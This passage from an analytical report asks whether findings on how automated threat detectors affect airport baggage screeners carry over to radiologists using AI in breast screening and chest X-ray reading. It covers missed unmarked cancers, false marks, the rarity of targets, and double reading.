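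In these percentages, the missed cancers are interval cancers, meaning those that came to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The published rates imply about 338 cancers detected at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 262 and 93 in the other group. The AI group had roughly 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the rise in the hit rate therefore came from cancers that, in the other group, had not come to light by the end of the follow-up. Finding those early may save lives, but some might never have caused illness.

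The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which met the researchers' standard that AI be no more than 20% worse. An unmarked cancer that a radiologist overlooked because of the AI would be among the interval cancers if it caused symptoms before the next screening. The published comparison does not separate interval cancers the AI had marked from those it had not. Even if it did, an unaided reading of the same images would be needed to tell which cancers radiologists missed because of the AI. The trial is good evidence that this kind of screening works at least as well as two radiologists without AI, but it does not measure omission errors.

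The result also depends on how a programme uses AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI replaced the first of two readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

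Like baggage screeners, individual radiologists would rarely learn of their own omission errors. In Britain, about 0.86% of screening mammograms show cancer. A radiologist who read 5,000 a year with an AI that marked 90% of cancers would see about 43 cancers, about four of them unmarked. If the AI lowered the radiologist's hit rate on those four by 32 percentage points, the radiologist would miss one or two more cancers a year. Those cancers might go undetected until the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening.

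## Which baggage findings carry over to radiology, and which do not?

Breast screening is the medical job most like baggage screening. In both, a trained person looks through a long series of X-ray images, nearly all harmless, and picks out the few that need a closer look. Gale, Purdy and Wooding, in *Designing out terrorism*, argue that psychologists should therefore be able to apply the larger body of research on medical images to bags. According to a National Academies committee, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American checkpoints, also wanted to learn from how doctors read CT scans. The reverse, applying baggage findings to patients, is safe only if the two jobs share the conditions that changed screeners' behaviour.

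### The two jobs in figures

The best figures for breast screening come from the Netherlands, where 874,391 women took part in 2024 (Gommers 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). Radiologists recalled 20,002 of them (2.3%), and 6,303 of those had cancer. About 2,200 more cancers a year are found within two years of a clear result. If all 2,200 were already present at screening, the prevalence is about 0.97%. For North America, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

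Figures for medical AI vary much more. In emergency patients, *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* found that software marked only 33% of lung nodules (small lumps), with a margin of error from 10% to 65%. Four other studies it cites found 60% to 82%. *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* followed patients in clinics outside chest medicine whose X-rays AI software had flagged. About 32% of them had a CT scan, and of those scanned, 71.5% had a confirmed nodule and 7% were diagnosed with lung cancer.

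| | Cabin baggage | Radiology | Source for radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Near zero for real threats; 2–4% with inserted threats and covert tests | 0.3–0.4% in North America, up to 0.97% in the Netherlands (breast cancer) | *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*; Gommers |
| Detector's miss rate | 10–25% of explosives | 18–40% of lung nodules in four studies, 67% in a fifth | *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* |
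| Detector's false alarm rate | 6–20% | 0.4–27% (lung nodules) | *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* |
| Detector's PPV | About 6% in the example of 1,000 bags | 72% for nodules and 7% for cancer, among flagged patients who had a CT scan | *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* |
| Time per case | At most 15 s, often about 6 s | 25 s for a mammogram without marks, 34 s with four or more | AuntMinnie |
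| Targets | Guns, knives, explosives and other prohibited articles, sometimes hidden on purpose | Masses, distorted tissue, asymmetries and calcium clusters | Gommers |
| Experience | About half the screeners in the simulator study had more than a year | Median of 14 years among the readers who tested Lunit | Taib and colleagues |
| Feedback on misses | Immediate for inserted threats | Months or years later, when the cancer comes to light | Gommers |
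| Second reader | None for a bag that the screener clears | Two radiologists in most of Europe, usually one in the United States | Gommers |
| When marks appear | With the image | With the image, or after the radiologist's own reading | Matsumoto and colleagues |
| Cost of a false alarm | A short delay and a bag search | More imaging, sometimes a biopsy, anxiety, and a lower chance that the woman returns for screening | Gommers |

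The reading times are closer than they look. A routine mammogram has four images, so 25 seconds is about six seconds per image.

The images differ more. Radiologists know what a normal breast looks like and can often compare the new mammogram with an earlier one. Donnelly and colleagues point out that bags have much less structure, so screeners have few expectations about where anything should be. Screeners also look for items that someone may have hidden on purpose, which is not a problem with tumours.

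Willingness to raise an alarm varies between countries as well as between jobs. American radiologists recall about 10% of women, partly because they fear being sued over a missed cancer. On the scale used for d′, Dutch and American radiologists' cut-offs for recall are about 0.85 apart, assuming healthy women's images look equally suspicious in both countries. In the worked example with an explosives detector, the absence of an alarm moved an ideal user's cut-off by almost the same amount. A miss rate measured in one country could therefore be far off in another, even if the AI and the cancers were the same.

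### What happens when the same test goes to different professionals?

Few studies compare professional searchers with each other or with novices. Those studies measure how well and how long people search, and most did not include automated detectors.

*Overcoming Hurdles in Translating Visual Search Research*, by Clark, Cain and colleagues, describes an experiment in which radiologists and students searched the same simple displays, some with more than one target. The two groups got about the same share of displays completely right, but the radiologists took longer and often ran into the 15-second limit, which students hardly ever did. On displays they finished in time, radiologists were better at finding a second target. The groups did equally well on an unrelated timing task, so the radiologists had probably not just tried harder.

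Adam Biggs and Stephen Mitroff found much the same with airport security officers in 2013. Matzen, Haass and colleagues report in *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition* that the officers were more accurate but slower than non-professionals on a general search task.

Matzen and colleagues tested eight professional analysts of radar images, eight colleagues who knew such images but did not search them for a living, and eight novices. On radar images, the analysts were right 74% of the time and took 9.5 seconds, while the novices were right 57% of the time and took 22.4 seconds. When searching for a letter T among similar shapes, both groups were right on about 83% of displays, but the analysts took 3.5 seconds and the novices 4.7. Radar analysts were therefore faster than novices on a general task, whereas screeners and radiologists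 were slower. This is a modest reason to expect screeners and radiologists to resemble each other more than either group resembles students.

Students and screeners may also differ for reasons other than practice. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* notes that many European airports use visual aptitude tests when they hire, so screeners may have been better searchers before training.

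Gale and colleagues compared baggage screening and radiology by the kinds of errors people make. They classify misses in which the eyes reached the target as detection errors if the eyes rested there for less than a second and as interpretation errors if they rested there longer. Most misses in medical images are of these two kinds. In an earlier experiment on IEDs, Gale and others found more interpretation errors than is usual with medical images. They suggest that judging whether something is a bomb may be an especially hard mental task, or that the bombs they used were hard to see. Either way, a frame that only shows where to look would do little to help a screener who has already looked there.

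### How much can an experiment with a detector tell a hospital?

The best argument for transfer is that one finding has already carried over, which is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images had one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other researchers found that doctors also miss a larger share of blood clots in the lungs and wrist fractures when these are rare.

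Psychologists had measured the effect with simple displays, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, then tested it in a working hospital. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than in the session, where cancer was common, so the effect also held for experts doing their own job.

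The effect of a missing mark should also carry over to radiology, because the formula for the ideal shift in cut-off is the same in baggage screening and mammography.

But the experiments differ from daily work in ways that may change the size of the effect and even its direction. Many use students because, as *Mammography to tomosynthesis* explains, professionals have little time and researchers have less control over real medical images. Students also have nothing at stake. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment in which people missed more second targets when they expected an electric shock than when they expected a harmless tone, although they found single targets just as well. A professional who worries about a lawsuit or a bomb may therefore search better or worse than a student.

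The mix of images is a more serious problem, and it affects the most direct medical study. In the test set that Taib and colleagues used, 14 of the 20 cases that the AI left unmarked (70%) had cancer, as did 26 of the 40 that it marked (65%). A missing mark was therefore no evidence of health, and a reader who knew these proportions would have ignored it. In ordinary screening, a missing mark is good evidence of health, so some shift towards "no recall" would be sensible. The baggage simulator study was more realistic in this respect, because only four of its 338 unframed images held a bomb.

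The forced choice between "threat" and "no threat" is closer to breast screening than to the rest of radiology. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for a sick patient writes a report, can express doubt and can suggest another test. In breast screening, the radiologist either recalls the woman or does not, much as a baggage screener rejects a bag or clears it. Even so, Dutch radiologists have a category for images that give too little information, and Donnelly and colleagues note that screeners may reject a bag only because they cannot be sure it is safe.

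### Missing marks, hard images and skilled readers

Medical data confirm that people miss more unmarked targets with a detector than without one. The evidence is better than in baggage screening because Taib's readers judged the same cancers with and without the AI. They recalled 32 percentage points fewer of the unmarked cancers when they used it.

The radiology studies do not yet confirm that the harm grows as the image gets harder. Even in the simulator study, most of the higher miss rate for bags may have come from the harder images themselves. The reanalysis of the older British mammography trial found that the effect of the marks varied with difficulty, but it did not isolate the cancers the program had missed.

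Signal detection theory suggests that the harm should grow with difficulty at first and then shrink. In the worked example, the absence of an alarm raises the ideal cut-off from 1.0 to 1.86. The user's chance of reporting an easy threat, with an average suspicion of 3, then falls by about 10 points, from 98% to 87%. The chance falls by 33 points for a threat of medium difficulty (1.5), but by only 22 points for a very hard one (0.5), from 31% to 9%, because users would miss most such threats anyway.

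This limit matters more in medicine, because many cancers are invisible on the mammogram. Gommers cites estimates that only 17% to 58% of the cancers found between screening rounds are visible on the earlier images in hindsight. No reader could find the rest on those images, with or without marks. The AI can do the most harm on cancers that a careful reader could find.

Skill gives less protection in the medical data than the screeners' results suggest. Well-trained screeners still found most IEDs that had no frame when the bombs were in ordinary bags, but Taib's experienced readers missed most of the unmarked cancers. In the mammography experiment with misleading AI categories, wrong advice impaired radiologists at every level of expertise (Imaging Technology News, 2023).

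These results are consistent if the protection comes from how clearly the person can see the particular target, which years in the job measure only roughly. A radiologist may recognise a spiky mass as quickly as a screener recognises a complete IED, while a faint distortion is closer to a bare explosive. Hospitals should therefore not assume that senior staff can cope with an AI that misses subtle cancers.

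### Do doctors believe alarms in proportion to their accuracy?

Screeners accepted more of a detector's alarms when a larger share of the alarms were correct, that is, when the positive predictive value (PPV) was higher. The medical studies did not vary the PPV while keeping everything else the same, so they do not test this finding directly.

The figures from routine care suggest a weaker link. Doctors in the chest X-ray study sent only about a third of flagged patients for CT, although 71.5% of the alarms they followed up were correct. They probably scanned the patients whose nodules looked most convincing, which would make the software look more accurate than it is. Their decision also differs from a screener's, because a doctor may agree that a small nodule is there and still decide that it does not need a scan.

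Readers in a study from Milan followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. This does not show whether they trusted the AI too much unless we also know how often they followed its correct recommendations.

In breast screening, the PPV of the marks can be as low as at an airport. The detector from the 1,000-bag example, with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, would have a PPV of about 4% at the Dutch prevalence. If radiologists reacted as screeners did, they would dismiss many correct marks. Lunit gives each mark a score, which could weaken or remove this reaction. A radiologist can take a score of 90 seriously while ignoring scores of 10, whereas every red frame on a bag looks the same.

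The answer matters for how companies set their thresholds. Taib and colleagues advise them to put avoiding missed cancers first, because readers can dismiss a false mark, but also to avoid adding marks, because these slow reading down. Lowering an AI's threshold catches more cancers but adds marks, and if the baggage finding holds in radiology, radiologists who saw more false marks would also believe the correct ones less. Only an AI that better separates cancers from healthy tissue can both miss fewer cancers and add fewer marks.

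### Marks in the wrong place

Miscues seem to do harm in both jobs. Screeners found fewer knives when some frames were misplaced, and readers in the older mammography study recalled fewer cancers when the program marked only places other than the cancer.

Huegli and colleagues note that medical studies and Goh's student experiment found larger effects than theirs, and suggest that the colours in their own images made threats easier to find. Differences between participants may also explain part of the gap. Huegli and colleagues describe the participants in Kunar and colleagues' study as radiologists, but they were members of the public.

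The small chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues is a further check because 12 of its lumps had no box anywhere and another 12 had a box in the wrong place. The table shows how many lumps each radiologist found without boxes and then with them, calculated from the published percentages.

| | 11 years' experience | 5 years | 1 year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box on the image (of 12) | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 | 20 → 17 |
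| Box in the wrong place (of 12) | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 | 21 → 15 |

Radiologists found six fewer lumps in all with misplaced boxes and three fewer with missing boxes, but one radiologist accounts for the entire loss. That radiologist also reported a lump in ten of the 12 healthy images with a false box, so their score of zero probably means that they pointed to the wrong spot each time and these answers counted as misses.

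Such a patient might fare better at a hospital than the score implies. A chest CT would also show the real lump, just as opening a bag to check a marked hairbrush may turn up the knife. A miscue is dangerous when the reader checks it, dismisses it, and then stops looking. Mammograms can have four or more marks, while no bag in the 2025 screener test had more than one, so radiologists have more false marks to dismiss per case. They can also check whether a suspicious spot appears in the other view of the same breast.

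### Software that looks for one thing

An explosives detector affects how screeners search for knives, which it isn't designed to detect. Similarly, a nodule detector could affect how radiologists search for a broken rib or pneumonia on the same chest X-ray. This problem hardly arises in mammography, where the AI and the radiologist look for the same disease.

Nobody seems to have tested the exact equivalent in radiology, a false alarm from a narrow detector in an image with a different disease. The closest study is *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007). Satisfaction of search is radiologists' name for the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding one. Sixteen observers read 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an artificial nodule added and once without. About half of the images also showed some other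 abnormality. A simulated detector marked the nodule whenever it was present and never made a mistake.

Adding a nodule lowered accuracy on the other abnormalities from 0.68 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop was not significantly different from the one in the team's earlier experiments without a detector, so perfect marks on nodules did not eliminate the drop or clearly make it larger. Observers with the detector were somewhat more reluctant to report the other abnormalities, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.052). Berbaum and colleagues think these observers may have searched less for those abnormalities.

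This is weak support for the baggage finding, because all the marks were correct and the comparison with unaided reading is between separate experiments. Radiologists might resist the effect better than screeners, since they found more second targets than students did in the simple displays and have no 15-second limit. But radiologists in emergency departments also read under time pressure, and there are more possible abnormalities in a chest than there are prohibited articles.

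### How much of the image people search

The medical studies disagree on whether people search less of an image when they have an aid. Novices who screened bags with an aid uncovered slightly less of each harmless image, and radiologists who read mammograms with AI looked at less of the breast. But all three radiologists in the chest X-ray study looked at more of the lungs when the AI's boxes were on. Median coverage rose from 68% to 86% for the most experienced radiologist, from 47% to 53% for the one with five years' experience, and from 62% to 74% for the newest. The radiologists also reached the lump 1.3 seconds sooner, and Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as finding fast and verifying thoroughly.

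Part of the increase may be an order effect, because the radiologists read every image first with boxes, and people may go faster through images they have seen before. Images with no box are the ones that matter for omission errors, and neither this study nor the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues gives the searched area for them.

If radiologists do search less when a mark is missing, they should miss more cancers. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of eye-tracking research on lung cancer, found a strong association between the share of the image that readers cover and their correct detections. Better readers might cover more, so the association does not prove that longer searching helps. And if most medical misses happen after the eyes have reached the abnormality, as Gale and colleagues say, searching a smaller area can explain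 only a minority of them. When the AI had missed the cancer, Taib's readers looked about as often and nearly as long at each spot (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), which fits a change in judgement better than a change in search.

### Double reading and the timing of marks

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, a safeguard that checkpoints lack. Gommers measured what the second reader adds, using about 3.2 million screening examinations from three countries. In the table, a cancer counts as found if either reader flagged the case before they discussed it. The third row shows what pairs would achieve if the two readers' misses were unrelated.

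| | Sweden | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by one reader | 63.0% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Cancers found by at least one of two | 70.3% | 83.0% | 81.6% |
| Expected if misses were unrelated | 86.3% | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| False alarms, one reader | 3.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| False alarms, at least one of two | 5.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% |

The second reader catches between a fifth and two fifths of the cancers that the first one misses. This share would be much higher if their misses were independent, but readers have trouble with the same cancers, and some cancers are invisible to everyone. The second reader's extra false alarms do not all lead to recalls, because the two readers or a third colleague settle disagreements.

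Double reading would reduce the effect of missing marks but not eliminate it. Suppose that each reader finds 39% of unmarked cancers with the AI and 71% without it, as in Taib's study, and that the second reader catches a fifth to two fifths of what the first one misses. The pair would then find 51% to 62% with the AI and 77% to 82% without it, a loss of 20 to 26 percentage points instead of 32. The loss is probably larger if both readers see the same unmarked image, because the missing mark makes both more likely to overlook the same cancer.

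A programme can keep the AI's opinion from the first reader, so that a missing mark cannot lead that reader to clear a cancer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this by replacing the second radiologist with AI on past examinations of 50,000 women from two British centres. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed a further decision. The final hit and false alarm rates were no more than five per cent worse than with two human readers, the margin that the researchers had set. The risk moves to the reader who settles disagreements, who may dismiss a colleague's finding because the AI did not mark it.

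Software can also show its marks after the radiologist has read the scan. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* found that radiologists who checked the software's results after reading lung scans picked up one more nodule per scan on average. This also leads to more follow-up scans, radiation and work. This order protects against omission errors only if readers do not withdraw their own findings when the software does not confirm them. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the Dutch group is testing whether AI information should appear as soon as the reader opens a case or only on request. The group is also developing ways to predict when the AI's output is uncertain, so that it could stay off in those cases.

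Some programmes may instead let software decide which images people see. American airports already do this with checked luggage. According to NIST, an officer looks at an image only if the scanner's algorithm flags something. As in alarm-only screening of cabin bags, nobody sees the threats that the software misses. In breast screening, this approach would help readers only slightly with the remaining images. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe's calculation that removing half of the cases would raise the prevalence of cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is still low enough for readers to miss cancers because they are rare.

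Double reading also lets radiologists learn about some of their misses, including omission errors. The paired readers disagreed on 2.3% of examinations in Sweden, 3.0% in England and 5.6% in Norway, and Gommers suggests that sessions in which colleagues review these cases could improve their reading. A radiologist would learn within days that a colleague had seen a cancer where the AI had put no mark. A baggage screener gets such feedback only for inserted threats.

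Gommers mentions that airports could use the same pairing methods if they ever introduced double reading of bags. The obstacle is time, because a Dutch mammogram can wait a day or two for both radiologists, while passengers are waiting at the checkpoint for their bags. An airport could reserve the second reading for bags with electronics, and it would gain most if the second screener judged the image without seeing the detector's frames.
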